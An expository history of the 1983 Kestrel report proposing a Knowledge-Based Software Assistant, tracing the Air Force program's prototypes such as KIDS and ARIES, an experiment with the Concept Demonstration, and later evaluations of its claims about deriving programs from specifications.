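# The 1983 Kestrel report on a Knowledge-Based Software Assistant and the Air Force program that followed

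## The Air Force's software problem and the 1983 study

The Knowledge-Based Software Assistant (KBSA) was a computer system that five researchers proposed in 1983 to help people write and maintain very large programs. The name also refers to the US Air Force research program that then tried to build it. Green, Luckham and colleagues (1983) set out the idea in about eighty pages in *Report on a Knowledge-Based Software Assistant*. They wanted programmers to derive each program step by step from an exact statement of what it must do, while a machine recorded the steps. Programmers would make later changes to that statement instead of to the finished code.

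The Kestrel Institute wrote the report for the Rome Air Development Center (RADC), an Air Force laboratory at Griffiss Air Force Base in Rome, New York. RADC opened in 1951 to work on radar, communications and similar electronics, and by the 1970s it was also paying for research on programming languages and methods. It became Rome Laboratory around 1990. The computer scientist Cordell Green founded Kestrel, a nonprofit research center in Palo Alto, California, in 1981, and it has drawn nearly all its income from government grants. The contract ran from June 1982 to June 1983, and RADC shared the cost with the Air Force Office of Scientific Research. Green and his colleagues dated their report June 15, 1983, and RADC issued it that August.

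### From a diagnostic expert system to an assistant

RADC had a different aim at first. A knowledge-based system is a program that stores facts and rules about a subject separately from the procedure that reasons with them, so people can add knowledge without rewriting the procedure. An expert system is a knowledge-based system whose rules come from specialists, such as mechanics who can tell from the symptoms which part of an engine has failed. By the late 1970s, a few of these systems were doing useful work. Four years after the study, Benner and White recalled in *The Knowledge-Based Software Assistant* that successes in geological analysis and locomotive maintenance had impressed RADC, as had Japan's announcement of its Fifth Generation program, a national effort to take the lead in advanced computing.

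RADC had looked into whether a machine could find faults in a program as it could in a locomotive, and the investigation found that it could not. A locomotive has a fixed design and belongs to a fleet of nearly identical ones, so mechanics have seen its breakdowns before. A large military program is more or less one of a kind, and hardly anyone had written down, in a form a machine could use, how such programs work in general or how any given one worked. In *Summary of KBSA-5*, White and Hoebel blamed the failure on a "dearth of formalized knowledge about software".

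The other hope of the period was automatic programming, in which a person states what a program should do and the machine works out the program. RADC had supported research on this too, but saw little chance that it would help soon. So the laboratory looked for a system that would leave the design decisions to people, carry out the tedious steps for them, and keep a complete record of what they decided. White and Hoebel called the result "a retreat from pure automatic programming". The earlier investigation had failed because nobody could supply a diagnostic system with knowledge about an existing program, but an assistant could collect that knowledge while people built a new one.

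This version of events comes from the sponsor, and really from one man, Douglas White of RADC. He co-wrote both accounts, which share several sentences nearly word for word, and the 1983 report acknowledges his guidance. Nothing in the report contradicts him, but the program's own managers wrote this history afterwards and may well have made it tidier than what happened.

The laboratory also had some experience with formal methods before the study, most of it discouraging. In late 1974 it began work on program verification, or proving mathematically that a program, given the inputs it expects, will stop and produce results that meet its specification. This was difficult for programs in ordinary languages, so in 1976 RADC began funding special languages for describing programs exactly. Benner and White admitted that they knew of no widespread adoption of either technique and that people found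 the special languages too unwieldy for extensive use. A third line of work, at Syracuse University from the mid-1970s, aimed to develop languages in which a programmer could express reasoning as well as calculation. RADC therefore knew in 1982 that exact specifications were hard for people to write and read, but the proposals in the study it commissioned would depend on them.

### The five authors

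Green and David Luckham chaired the group. Green had earlier worked on program synthesis, in which a machine constructs a program from a statement of the desired result. His 1969 Stanford thesis used theorem proving to answer questions. A machine that proves an answer exists can also return the answer if it keeps track of the proof, and the same method can produce a program. The IT History Society credits him with the theoretical foundation of logic programming, which grew out of this idea. The work continued at Kestrel in a project named CHI. *Research on Knowledge-Based Software Environments at Kestrel Institute* (Smith, Kotik and Westfold, 1985) describes how the Kestrel researchers wrote a very abstract description of CHI's own compiler and then used that compiler to produce itself from the description. They had built only key portions of a prototype, but it was a working example of the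 kind of system the 1983 study recommended.

Luckham, at Stanford, had worked on program verification. Robert Balzer of the Information Sciences Institute, a research center at the University of Southern California, and Thomas Cheatham of Harvard had both worked on transformation systems, which turn an abstract program into an efficient one by applying rewrite rules. Charles Rich of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had worked on the Programmer's Apprentice. In *Understanding LISP Programs*, Rich and Shrobe (1974) had proposed a tool that would connect a program's code, its comments, and the programmer's intentions to a stored body of programming techniques. They planned a prototype that could answer questions about simple Lisp programs and detect bugs in them.

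All five were already committed to some part of what they recommended before RADC commissioned the study. They also chose not to survey competing approaches, saying that surveys already existed and that the planning effort had to be kept within bounds. Their reference list has four entries. That November, *Software Technology in the 1990's* (Balzer, Cheatham and Green, 1983) presented the new method to a wider readership in the magazine *Computer*.

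### How large the problem was

The military had moved functions into software partly because software is easier to change than equipment. The F-111 aircraft allowed an unusually clean comparison because some versions used analog circuits for avionics that were similar to those built in software on others. The Department of Defense's *Software Technology for Adaptable Reliable Systems (STARS) Program Strategy* (1983), a plan for a seven-year effort to improve military software, reports that for a number of changes tracked through both designs, the hardware change cost fifty times as much as the software change and took three times as long.

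By the early 1980s this flexibility had become expensive. An industry association put the annual cost of software embedded in military equipment at $5 to $6 billion in 1982, and forecast $32 billion by 1990. Drawing on the STARS plan, Green and colleagues wrote that merely doubling productivity would save the Defense Department $2.5 to $3 billion a year and repay the investment more than 200 times over. The savings figure is half of the 1982 cost. It is right only if the whole cost falls in proportion to the labor needed and the services keep the savings instead of ordering more software. Given the forecast, it seems unlikely that they would keep the savings. The factor of 200 was based on the Department's planned spending on STARS, so it does not apply to KBSA, which was a separate and longer undertaking.

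The argument relied more on a second comparison. Green and colleagues wrote that better programming languages and better management had made software development roughly twice as productive, while hardware performance had grown a thousandfold. The body of the report put the productivity gain slightly more cautiously, at "far less than an order-of-magnitude" over fifteen to twenty years. The comparison is between different things, what people produce and how fast machines run, but the conclusion they drew from it is narrower and easier to accept. They concluded that as computing power becomes cheap, the usefulness of computers is limited by people's ability to build programs and keep them up to date.

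The programs they had in mind had more than a million instructions and were for weapons or for command and control. Each took more than a hundred programmers several years to write and then needed at least a decade of maintenance. The Department gave similar figures for projects such as the B-1B bomber and the Aegis naval defense system, which often needed hundreds of people for five years or more and could cost over $100 million in software alone.

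The two documents give different causes for the software problem. The Department of Defense blamed a combination of inadequate technology, unsuitable purchasing and management practices, and a shortage of skilled people. It proposed to work on all of these gradually, and cited one conservative estimate that productivity could rise fourfold. Green and colleagues expected diminishing returns from further such improvements. They thought the ordinary way of producing software had one fundamental flaw, and that no large gain was possible without removing it.

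### Why maintenance fails

"Report on a Knowledge-Based Software Assistant" argues that programmers turn a description of what is wanted into working code informally and leave almost no record of how they did it. Years later, maintainers have only the code, without the reasoning behind it. They have to make their changes there, even though it is the worst place to make them, because the original programmers optimized the code for speed.

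Green and colleagues mention in passing a program that produces monthly reports for users who now want weekly ones. With some detail filled in, the case shows what they meant. Suppose that an air base uses a program to track spare parts. Each time a clerk hands out a part, the program stores an issue: which part, how many, and the date. The monthly report has a simple definition:

report(p, m) = the sum of quantity(i) over every issue i for which part(i) = p and month(i) = m

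This is a small formal specification, a statement of what a program must do, written in a language with exact meaning that a machine can process. The formula specifies whether to count by calendar month or by the last thirty days, which an English request for "monthly usage" leaves open. A specification is executable if a machine can also run it directly, even slowly, so users can try it before anyone writes the real program.

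Running the specification directly would be slow here, because the computer would search the whole history of issues for every line of the report. So the programmer has the program keep a running total for each part, add to it whenever a clerk enters an issue, and print and reset it at the end of the month. Replacing the repeated sum with a stored total is a transformation, a rule that rewrites part of a specification or program into a more concrete or faster form, ideally without changing what it computes. This transformation is correct only if every routine that adds, corrects or cancels an issue also adjusts the total, so several routines in different places now handle what was one line in the specification.

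Other programmers then build on the shortcut. The routine that reorders stock estimates demand from last month's total, because that total is already in memory. Disk space is expensive, so a third routine deletes the individual issues at the end of each month, which is harmless as long as nobody needs more than the totals.

Now the users ask for weekly reports. In the specification, month(i) = m simply becomes week(i) = w. In the code, the obvious patch is to print the totals and reset them every week. The reports are then correct, but the reordering routine now reads demand totals about a quarter of the size it was written for, and the base slowly runs short of parts. The program also cannot produce weekly figures for last spring, because it has deleted the issues. A maintainer reading the source can see that a number is added to and set to zero, but not that it represents a sum over a month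 or that two other routines depend on its doing so.

Green and colleagues described two effects of this kind. Optimization spreads information, making one part of a program rely on what happens to be known in another, and it replaces simple ideas with complicated but efficient substitutes. Both effects make the program harder to understand and add dependencies among its parts. They result from ordinary decisions, such as how to represent information, which algorithm to use, and what to store and what to recompute, and one decision often determines whether another is sensible. In the example, deleting the issues makes sense only because of the earlier decision to keep totals. Green and colleagues added that managers are puzzled by how long a change like this one takes because they think about a system at the level of its specification, where the change looks trivial.

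The 1983 report traced the usual way of working to a time when computers were scarce and expensive and people were not, so it made sense to use a lot of human effort to save a little computing. The habit persisted even as computers became cheaper relative to labor. According to the report, better tools of the usual kind could not make up for it, because they deal only with the products of programming, while the missing knowledge lies in the process.

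This account of how a change goes wrong is convincing, and most people who have maintained an old program will recognize it. But Green and colleagues gave no measurements of how much of the military's maintenance bill it explained, and did not count the failed or expensive changes that a record of earlier decisions would have prevented. The Department's planners, looking at the same projects, traced much of the rising cost to requirements that were badly defined or kept changing. Green and colleagues took it for granted that users' needs would keep changing for as long as a system was in use, and asked why each change had to cost so much.

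## The authors' case for deriving programs from specifications

Nobody would rebuild a million-instruction program by hand every time its specification changed, so the proposal by Green and colleagues depends on how much of the rebuilding a machine can do.

### Growing a specification and checking it

Specifications of the period tended to appear in complete form, often only after the program existed. Green and colleagues wanted the developer to begin with a very small formal specification, the kernel, and build it up with commands called evolution transformations. Each command changes the specification's meaning in a defined way, such as adding an exception to a normal case or giving a process an extra function, and updates everything affected. The kernel for the spare-parts program might state only that clerks issue parts. Later commands would add a date to each issue and then an exception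 for parts on loan. The machine records every command, so a developer can go back and alter an early step.

Green and colleagues expected the first full version of a specification to be wrong. Only the users could check it against what they wanted, but users of a military system would rarely be able to read a formal specification. The 1983 report therefore recommended three ways of showing it to them. They could run it on test cases, using a compiler that made it fast enough for testing but not for actual use. They could read an English paraphrase. Or they could have the machine execute it symbolically, leaving the inputs unspecified so that one run covers a whole class of cases.

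Some of this already worked on a small scale. From January 1981 RADC had paid Balzer's group to build tools for Gist, the group's specification language. *Tools for Specification Validation and Understanding* (Balzer, Cohen and Swartout, 1983) describes a program that translates Gist into English and another that executes it symbolically. The group had meant the translation for people who could not read Gist, and was surprised that experienced Gist users also found errors with it, because they noticed things in the English that they had overlooked in the notation.

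Their example was a machine that sorts parcels. A box enters at a source and moves to a switch, which sends it into one of two bins. *The GIST Behavior Explainer* (Swartout, 1983) describes a test the group ran with these steps: insert a box, move a box, insert a box, move a box, set the switch, and move a box twice. The steps did not specify which box to move. At the fourth step, one box was at the switch and another at the source, and either seemed free to move. The system inferred that the box at the switch had to move, a restriction that no single line of the specification contains. Moving the other box would have put it on the switch, and the next step was to set the switch, which is forbidden while a box is on it.

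That specification was about fifty lines long and described a system with one switch, so it provided real but limited evidence for this part of the proposal. Swartout called the tools laboratory prototypes and wrote that they would not be enough for much larger specifications. The symbolic evaluator drew conclusions without any guide to which ones mattered, and a larger specification might produce enough of them to overwhelm the user.

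### Deriving the program

Once the users accept the specification, the developer and the machine turn it into an efficient program by replacing one piece at a time with something more concrete. During this process the text is part specification and part code, so both must be written in a single wide-spectrum language that can express everything from abstract specification to efficient code.

Green and colleagues divided the work into strategic and tactical steps. The developer makes the strategic choices, such as which algorithm to use. The tactical steps prepare the text so that a transformation fits, and tidy it up afterwards. Experience with early systems had shown that tactical steps greatly outnumber strategic ones, so the machine had to take over the tactical steps. Balzer's institute was already gaining experience of this with Gist, and Feather (1984), in *Specification and Transformation*,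 drew lessons from that experience for both specifying and transforming.

An invented example shows how the steps fit together. Suppose that two listening posts each keep a log of 1,000 radio signals. Each record has a time, in whole seconds, and a status, active or canceled. The users want the records in log A that also appear in log B, and the specification treats two records as the same if their times are equal:

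common(A, B) = every a in A for which some b in B has time(a) = time(b)

A machine can run this directly by comparing every record in A with every record in B, which takes 1,000,000 comparisons. The derivation has three steps:

1. The machine rewrites the condition as "time(a) belongs to T", where T is the set of all the times in B.
2. T is the same for every a, so the machine moves its construction out of the search. The program then builds T once instead of 1,000 times.
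3. The developer decides to store T in a hash table, which puts each value at a position calculated from the value itself, so the program can usually find it in one step. This transformation has a precondition: the program must be looking for an exactly equal value.

The developer made one decision, and the finished program takes about 2,000 steps, with about 1,000 to fill the table and 1,000 to look up the records of A.

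Now the users ask for active records only. The specification becomes "every active a in A for which some active b in B has time(a) = time(b)", and the machine replays the derivation. T now holds only the times of active records, but it is still the same for every a, and the program still looks for an equal value, so every step still applies and nobody has to decide anything. A programmer patching the code would have had to add the check both where the program fills the table and where it searches it, and could easily have missed one.

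Then the posts' clocks turn out to disagree slightly, and the users ask for times within five seconds of each other. The condition is now |time(a) − time(b)| ≤ 5, so the precondition for the hash step no longer holds. Signals at 12:00:00 and 12:00:03 should match, but their positions in the table are unrelated. The machine can detect this and stop, and a person must choose again. One option is to sort both logs by time and sweep through them together, which takes roughly 20,000 comparisons for the sorting and a few thousand for the sweep. Another is to keep the table and look up all eleven acceptable times for each record, which takes about 12,000 steps but works only because the times are in whole seconds. If the logs already arrive in time order, they don't need sorting, and the sweep takes the fewest steps.

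Green and colleagues gave three reasons why machines were bad at making such choices. The choices depend on one another, there were few ways to estimate how good one was while others remained open, and nobody knew what order to make them in, since good designers work in very different orders.

They still expected that rebuilding a program by replay after a change would take a small percentage of the effort of first deriving it, and that the first derivation would take a small percentage of the effort of ordinary programming. They offered no measurements for either figure. In the example, the saving depends entirely on the kind of change. The request for active records required no work from the developer, but the five-second rule reopened the main decision. Replay later became a research subject of its own, and Hasker's doctoral thesis, *The Replay of Program Derivations*, calls the whole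 approach "promising though radical".

The method would also have helped the air base with its spare parts. The specification would have stated the reordering rule on its own line, in terms of a month's demand, and a switch to weekly reports would not have changed that line. But replay rebuilds programs, not data, so it could not have recovered the records the old program had deleted.

### What the proof covers

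In ordinary program verification, the proof comes after the program. Under the 1983 proposal, "the development and the proof of correctness will be co-derived". Call the specification P0 and the versions after each step P1, P2 and P3. If every step produces a version equivalent to the one before it, then

P0 ≡ P1 ≡ P2 ≡ P3

and the final program computes what the specification states. The record of the derivation is already the proof, and the program is correct by construction, meaning that its agreement with the specification follows from how the developer and the machine derived it.

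This approach works only if someone proves that each transformation preserves meaning whenever its precondition holds, and the machine checks that precondition at every use. A faulty transformation in the catalog would put the same error into every program that relied on it. Green and colleagues mention this requirement in a parenthesis, but it is hard to meet. The proofs require an exact account of what the language's constructs mean. By their own description, such accounts did not yet deal satisfactorily with parts of memory management and needed extending to cover parallel processing. A large command-and-control program would probably need both.

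The proof is also limited to showing that the program meets its specification. The original program for the two listening posts met its specification but still missed matches, because nobody had thought about the clocks. Green and colleagues accepted this limit and wanted developers to use the effort they saved to check specifications with users.

They also predicted that in the long term "program testing will disappear as a separate activity". They reasoned that tests serve two purposes. Some help users find out whether a system does what they want, and users could run these on the specification before anyone wrote the program. Others catch mistakes made in turning a design into code, and a verified derivation would make most of these unnecessary. Until then, the assistant would store each test with the part of the system it applied to and, after a change, rerun only the relevant tests.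 It would not test parts produced by correctness-preserving transformations.

The prediction is weaker than it sounds, because the tests users need would continue but be called validation. Equivalence also concerns only a program's results, not its speed. In the authors' plan for the middle years, the assistant runs test cases to measure performance. This is still testing of the finished program, and it matters in a weapon system, where a correct answer can come too late.

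### The assistant and its timetable

Green and colleagues divided the KBSA into facets for requirements, specification validation, development, performance, testing, reuse and portability, documentation, and project management. The facets would appear to the user as a single assistant and share a knowledge base containing the specification, the derivation, the tests and the reasons for each decision. An activities coordinator would apply the project's rules, which managers would write in a formal language. A rule might require that a changed module pass its tests, have its documentation updated and get a manager's approval before release. Staff would also write messages to each other in a form the machine could interpret, so a manager could track progress on repairing a reported bug.

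Each facet was to develop through the same stages. A testing facet, for instance, would first store facts, such as which version of a module a test last ran on. Next it would draw inferences from them and detect contradictions, and then carry out actions on command after checking their preconditions. Finally, a user would give it a goal, such as making a module ready for release, and it would work out which tests to run. Some facets might eventually acquire new knowledge on their own, though the authors expected this to remain very difficult in some areas.

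The plan ran for up to 15 years:

| Period | The whole system | The development facet |
|---|---|---|
| Short term, 3–5 years | Separate facets, and a working coordinator joined to at least one of them | The developer picks each step, and the machine performs and records it |
| Mid term, up to 10 years | Integrated systems of many facets | The machine finds short sequences of steps toward a stated goal and adapts old derivations to changed specifications |
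| Long term, 10–15 years | Prototypes that combine all the facets | The machine also suggests which earlier decisions to change for the sake of speed |

Under the plan, several groups would first build competing frameworks, and the better ones would set the standards for everyone else. Green and colleagues called the integration planned for the middle years the "watershed test" of whether the idea worked. Benner and White explain that RADC turned the plan into three rounds of contracts. Balzer and colleagues had looked ahead to the 1990s in the title of their magazine article, but in 1992, as the first research phase ended, Chase and Reubenstein were still assessing the short-term goals in a review for Rome Laboratory.

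The 1983 plan is also inconsistent about when the wide-spectrum language would be available. The language is among the short-term goals of the development facet, and a half-finished derivation can't be written down without it. But according to the chapter on supporting technology, only a plan for producing such a language should be possible by the middle years. If that chapter was right, the central part of the method would have had to wait most of a decade for its language.

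### Two deliberate omissions

Green and colleagues left out fully automatic program synthesis, although researchers had built such systems for small problems. *Synthesis* (1979) describes one, DEDALUS, which derived programs by repeatedly transforming specifications, using rules about subjects such as numbers, lists and sets. Green and colleagues argued that, at any given time, experts with machine assistance can implement more abstract languages than a machine can compile alone. A project that required full automation would therefore have to write its specifications in a less abstract language. As compilers improved, the KBSA would incorporate the improvements and its specification language would become more abstract.

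This is a good reason for not waiting, but it conflicts with the promise of easy maintenance. Replay saves effort to the extent that the machine can adjust the derivation by itself. A more abstract language leaves more decisions to people, and any change to the specification can reopen some of them. For a system that changes every month, a less abstract language that a machine can compile without help might well be the better choice. Green and colleagues did not weigh the two against each other.

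Barstow, in *A Perspective on Automatic Programming*, gives a different reason for keeping people involved. After studying software that interprets measurements from oil wells, and building an experimental system to write such software, he concluded that knowledge of the task matters at least as much as logical deduction or knowledge of programming. The listening posts are an example. Whether to sort the logs depends on whether the posts send them in time order, which a developer could find out by asking but not from a catalog of programming rules. Green and colleagues planned to give the assistant models of particular fields, but mostly in the middle years, and they doubted that anyone could supply a complete set in advance.

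They also left out translating ordinary English into formal specifications. They reasoned that a translator needs a formal language to translate into, so the language should come first and others could work on the translator separately. Including it, they wrote, would be an "unneeded dilution of focus and energy". They did keep the easier direction, from formal language to English, and they let the requirements facet accept a mixture of formal statements, restricted English and plain text that the machine would only store. They already had experience with the problem. Balzer's *Meta-Evaluation as a Tool for Program Understanding* (1977) had described a running system that used context to work out what the informal parts of a specification meant.

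The order they chose is sensible, but they understated the difficulty of English by treating it as a matter of user interface. They forecast that most of the human work in software would eventually go into defining requirements, and people start that work with only an informal idea of what they want. Two years later, in *A 15 Year Perspective on Automatic Programming*, Balzer (1985) counted acquiring the specification and making sure it was the intended one as parts of automatic programming itself.

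## What was built, and what the reviews and experiments found

RADC awarded the first contracts in 1985, and within seven years its contractors had built prototypes of most of the facets in the 1983 plan. They had made much less progress on joining the facets into a single assistant, which Green and colleagues had planned for the later phases.

### The first prototypes

Donald Elefante of RADC described the early contracts in the overview that opens Sunderhaft's *4th Annual Knowledge Based Software Assistant Conference Proceedings* (1990). The main ones were these:

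| Part of the KBSA | Contractor | Start | What the prototype did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Sanders Associates | 1985 | Accepted notes, diagrams and figures, and looked for contradictions |
| Specification | Information Sciences Institute | 1985 | Changed Gist specifications with more than 100 editing commands |
| Project management | Kestrel Institute | 1985 | Tracked tasks and warned managers when someone broke a project rule |
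| Performance | Kestrel Institute | 1985 | Chose data structures and removed wasted work from loops |
| Framework | Honeywell | 1986 | Held shared information and passed it between facets |

The Sanders prototype is a good example of these systems. An analyst could type notes, draw diagrams or fill in a spreadsheet, and the program translated everything into one internal description. For example, the description might contain a rule that an air traffic display cannot update more often than the radar sweeps. If the analyst entered a sweep every 12 seconds and a display update every 5, the program could point out the conflict and help correct it.

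RADC had based the facets on the ordinary stages of software development, and it let each contractor find its own solutions because nobody yet understood the stages well enough to describe them formally. As a result, the contractors built on different foundations. The Information Sciences Institute used Gist, Sanders used its own system, SOCLE, and Kestrel used Refine, a language sold by a company that had grown out of Kestrel. A machine could compile all of Refine but could not fully execute Gist, which was more expressive.

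The 1983 plan had counted on one wide-spectrum language for everything. In *An Assessment of KBSA and a Look Towards the Future*, Chase and Reubenstein (1992) reviewed the first phase for the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that does research for the government. They found that the groups still had no agreed language and no common model of the field a program was for, although the plan seemed to assume that all the facets would share such a model.

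Honeywell's framework might have forced some agreement, but it connected the facets only loosely and let each keep its own language. Chase and Reubenstein judged that it had little effect on the rest of the program, apart from getting the contractors to use the same programming language, Common Lisp, and the same display system. They thought RADC had started the framework too early, before suitable databases existed or anyone knew what the facets needed to share.

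The plan called for a working activities coordinator within five years, but this also came late. RADC awarded a contract for a proper coordination language only toward the end of the phase, and its developers demonstrated the language by specifying and running an election. In the meantime, Kestrel had to build its own message handling for the project management facet. Budget cuts ended Kestrel's project management contract early, though RADC resumed the work in 1987. RADC awarded no contracts for the testing and documentation facets.

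### Deriving algorithms with KIDS

Kestrel's prototype of the development facet, the Kestrel Interactive Development System (KIDS), came closest to what Green and colleagues had proposed. The developer first writes a domain theory, which defines the types, functions and laws of the subject, and then states the problem in those terms. The developer then picks a general method, such as divide-and-conquer or global search, from a menu, and KIDS adapts it to the problem.

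For example, suppose an airline has eight crews and eight flights, and wants to list every way of giving each flight a different, qualified crew. There are 8! = 40,320 ways to match crews to flights, and the most obvious program would check them all. Global search fills the flights one at a time. If it gives the first flight to an unqualified crew, no later choice can fix the mistake, so the program can skip all 7! = 5,040 arrangements that begin that way. KIDS included a theorem prover, RAINBOW II, to prove the facts that such steps depend on. The developer could then apply optimizations and choose some of the data structures with help from the performance facet, which selected the rest.

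Chase and Reubenstein called these derivations impressive and noted that KIDS and the performance facet had already met some of the plan's goals for its middle years. But KIDS worked only on fairly small problems involving combinatorial algorithms, which search through many possible arrangements. It did not yet handle programs that keep and change stored data, respond to interrupts, recover from errors, or do several things at once. A command-and-control system has to do all of these, so KIDS provided evidence for the method only in a kind of programming that such systems may not need much.

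KIDS could also replay a derivation. At the 1989 conference, Allen Goldberg of Kestrel was to derive a program that calculated simple statistics, such as the mean and variance of a sample, then change the specification and replay the steps. The replay relied on syntactic matching, which compares expressions by form, not meaning. Such a matcher can fail to match "x ≤ y" with "not (x > y)", though the two are equivalent for numbers. Chase and Reubenstein described this form of replay as limited and gave no figures for the effort it saved. The demonstration could not settle whether replay would take a small percentage of the work of the first derivation, as Green and colleagues had estimated.

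### Whether maintenance could move to the specification

Chase and Reubenstein called maintaining the specification instead of the code "a beautiful idea in theory". The idea assumes that people do the work up to an agreed specification and that a machine can then repeat the rest automatically. But a developer had to guide the derivation from the first specification to a more detailed one, and then tune the resulting program. For a weapon system, someone also had to fit the program to the equipment.

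The difference matters most in how long a change takes. With a compiler, a maintainer can change the specification in the afternoon and have a new program the next morning, but with an assisted derivation, the maintainer may have to wait while people remake many decisions. Chase and Reubenstein concluded that the "astounding productivity gains" people associated with the idea might not happen.

They did not think this was fatal. Even if the machine could not repeat a derivation, it could record one, and the record would guide whoever had to redo the work. It would also be good documentation, the lack of which was the problem the 1983 report had started from. For these reasons they still expected "dramatic gains". The reply is reasonable, but it concedes a lot, because a record that people consult helps in the way good design notes do, and somebody still has to redo the work.

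They expected programmers to keep writing some code by hand and connecting it to code from the KBSA. The complete program would then no longer be correct by construction, so somebody would have to test it. The assistant could offer little help with testing, because RADC had not yet commissioned the testing facet.

The second round of contracts was already under way. ARIES combined the requirements and specification prototypes. When a user redrew part of a diagram, ARIES identified the kind of change and found an evolution transformation to make it in the underlying specification. Chase and Reubenstein thought evolution transformations were probably the most successful idea from the specification facet. However, ARIES had few transformations for turning informal requirements into formal specifications. Lack of money had also reduced the scope of the whole second phase.

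### An experiment with the Concept Demonstration

Andersen Consulting (now Accenture) built the Concept Demonstration to show several facets working together. It combined parts of the requirements, code development and project management facets and applied them to air traffic control, according to *KBSA Life Cycle Evaluation* (Boehm, Brown and Bose, 1999).

In late 1994, Sasso ran an experiment at three sites, which he reports in *Empirical Evaluation of KBSA Technology* (1997). He compared the Concept Demonstration with a reduced version of it, because differences in menus and terminology would have obscured the effect of the KBSA features in a comparison with another product. Walt Scacchi of the University of Southern California decided which functions the leading commercial design tools already had. The reduced version kept those and lacked the more advanced evolution transformations.

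Suppose a specification stores each aircraft's airline as an attribute of the aircraft, and an analyst wants to make it a relation between aircraft and airlines. With the reduced version, the analyst defines the relation and then removes the attribute. The full version had a single command for this, Attribute-to-Relation. Another command, Bundle, gathered several properties into a new type, and a third added the reverse of an existing relation, such as the one from airlines back to aircraft.

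Programmers differ greatly in speed, so Sasso had each subject do equivalent tasks with both versions and compared the two times. Because people also get faster with practice, subjects used the reduced version first in one pair of sessions and the full version first in the other. The training and exercises took two days, and the software logged the time of every action. After two pilot runs, Sasso revised the training and the tasks and discarded the pilot results.

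The full version was faster in 96 of 99 matched tasks. Sasso's text gives 45, 22 and 27 pairs for the three groups, a total of 94, but his tables list 50 pairs for the first group, so 99 is correct.

| Group | People with usable task times | Matched tasks | Time with the reduced version, as a multiple of time with the full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval Postgraduate School | 7 | 50 | 2.7 |
| Andersen Consulting | 4 | 22 | 2.0 |
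| University of Cincinnati | 3 | 27 | 2.7 |
| All | 14 | 99 | 2.5 |

Sasso's summary reports an improvement by a factor of up to 2.7, the figure for the best groups. The average was 2.5, partly because of a few very large differences, and the median of the 99 results was about 1.9. The gain also depended on the command. Tasks that suited the Bundle command took 3.2 times as long without it, while adding a reverse relation took only 1.8 times as long by hand. The Andersen consultants had the most professional experience and gained the least.

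Sasso also checked how complete the specifications were at the end of an exercise for eight subjects with full records. Average completeness rose from 83 to 94 percent among the four consultants and from 85 to 98 percent among four military officers. His main findings, on the speed of individual tasks and on completeness, were both statistically significant.

The consultants finished the whole exercise about 20 percent sooner on average with the full version, and the officers about 10 percent sooner, but one officer took almost a third longer, and the overall difference was not significant. With eight people, the experiment could easily have missed a real saving. Still, a saving of 10 or 20 percent is far less than a factor of 2.5, probably because the commands sped up only some of the work and the subjects spent the rest of their time on things such as reading, finding their way around the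 system, and typing.

The result has several limitations. All 99 pairs came from 14 people, so they are not independent evidence. Sasso dropped some pairs in which a subject had the advanced command available but did the task the old way, so the figures describe how fast the commands were when people used them. He also chose tasks that suited the commands the system already had, and acknowledged that developers of a later system would not be able to do this. Sasso worked for the firm that had built the Concept Demonstration and coauthored its final report.

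More importantly, the experiment covered only changes to existing specifications, which the subjects made through diagrams. Few of them knew a formal specification language, and two days was not long enough to teach them one. They derived no code and hardly used the system's record of development history. Sasso thought these missing features would have increased the benefit, and that he had been generous to the reduced version. He may have been right, but the experiment did not test the central proposal of 1983, which was to derive a program and replay the derivation after a change. Rome Laboratory was promising much more. *A knowledge-based approach to software development* says in its abstract that the KBSA "will achieve orders of magnitude improvement in productivity and quality".

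### What companies used

Sasso also emailed researchers in the field to ask for examples of related technology in practical use. Motorola supplied the example closest to the 1983 proposal. Its engineers used transformations to turn specifications into programs of 2,000 to 3,000 lines for real-time communications devices. They reported that coding took less than a third of the usual time, and that the generated code was somewhat smaller than handwritten code and usually ran at least as fast. Real-time devices are a more demanding case than the algorithms KIDS dealt with, so the report is encouraging. But Motorola had not published the figures, and the programs were hundreds of times smaller than the ones RADC was worried about.

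Other companies used the technology on programs they already had. Boeing built a tool for reworking old COBOL programs and applied it to systems of around 750,000 lines. Boeing staff said the work would not have been feasible without the tool. IBM's Toronto laboratory built a tool that automatically inspected the code of a large database product. Because Sasso looked for applications, the survey provides little evidence of how often such projects failed.

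Both of these tools used Refine, a language sold by Reasoning Systems. The company had combined Refine with software that could read programs in about six widely used languages, and sold the result for reverse engineering, which means working out a program's structure from its code. Chase and Reubenstein called the company the "clearest success" of the KBSA project and reported that it had many high-technology clients.

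Nobody had planned for Refine to be used in reverse engineering. The 1983 report proposed that maintainers stop working on code, and neither the KBSA prototypes nor the Concept Demonstration could do reverse engineering. But customers had a great deal of old code and no derivations for any of it. Refine's patterns and rewrite rules, among other features, made it good for analyzing programs as well as deriving them. Chase and Reubenstein wanted the KBSA to include reverse engineering so that it could help with systems already in service and gradually convert them. The program deserves only part of the credit for Refine, because Kestrel was already using the language in its first KBSA contract.

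### The last system and the end of the program

Andersen Consulting worked on the last large prototype, the Advanced Development Model, from December 1992 to July 1997. *Knowledge-Based Software Assistant Advanced Development Model (KBSA/ADM)* (Faris, Benner and colleagues, 1998) describes a set of tools written in C++ around a shared database. One tool managed a project's tasks, another collected requirements and the arguments for and against them, and a third was for designing programs in a specification language called ARGO. Small programs called critics examined the work and suggested improvements.

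This system was better integrated than anything before it, but more modest. The contract called for it to support one to four developers and applications of 50,000 lines, far smaller than the programs the 1983 report was meant for. Faris and colleagues considered ARGO, the tool for specifications and code, the weakest of the set. They described its language and modeling support as rudimentary and said it could generate C++ header files, which mostly declare the parts of a program rather than implement them. None of the three main tools derived algorithms as KIDS had. Syracuse University, which evaluated the system, added a tool that brought ordinary source code into the database, and this compensated for some of ARGO's shortcomings.

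The program's final system was strongest at recording requirements, decisions and tasks, and weakest at turning specifications into programs. Faris and colleagues considered the project a success, but left open what development process the system's users should follow and whether its parts helped developers build complex software.

In a separate evaluation for the Air Force, Boehm and colleagues were less favorable. They found that the Advanced Development Model was not robust or scalable enough to bring appreciable benefits to critical military projects. Commercial products such as Rational Rose, a tool for designing object-oriented programs, had overtaken much of it. Boehm and colleagues recommended adding specialized KBSA tools to commercial environments instead of building a rival environment.

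They remained optimistic about the underlying ideas. They forecast that commercial technology and normal Defense Department practice would cut the effort for a 100,000-line missile program from about 505 person-months in 1998 to about 64 by 2013. Well-funded KBSA research, together with a related military program on evolving complex software, could reduce it by a further factor of six. They expected most of that further gain to come from reusing and generating software within a particular field, such as missiles. These figures are estimates that they entered into a cost model, with some checking by outside experts. The KBSA systems at the time had not demonstrated gains on that scale.

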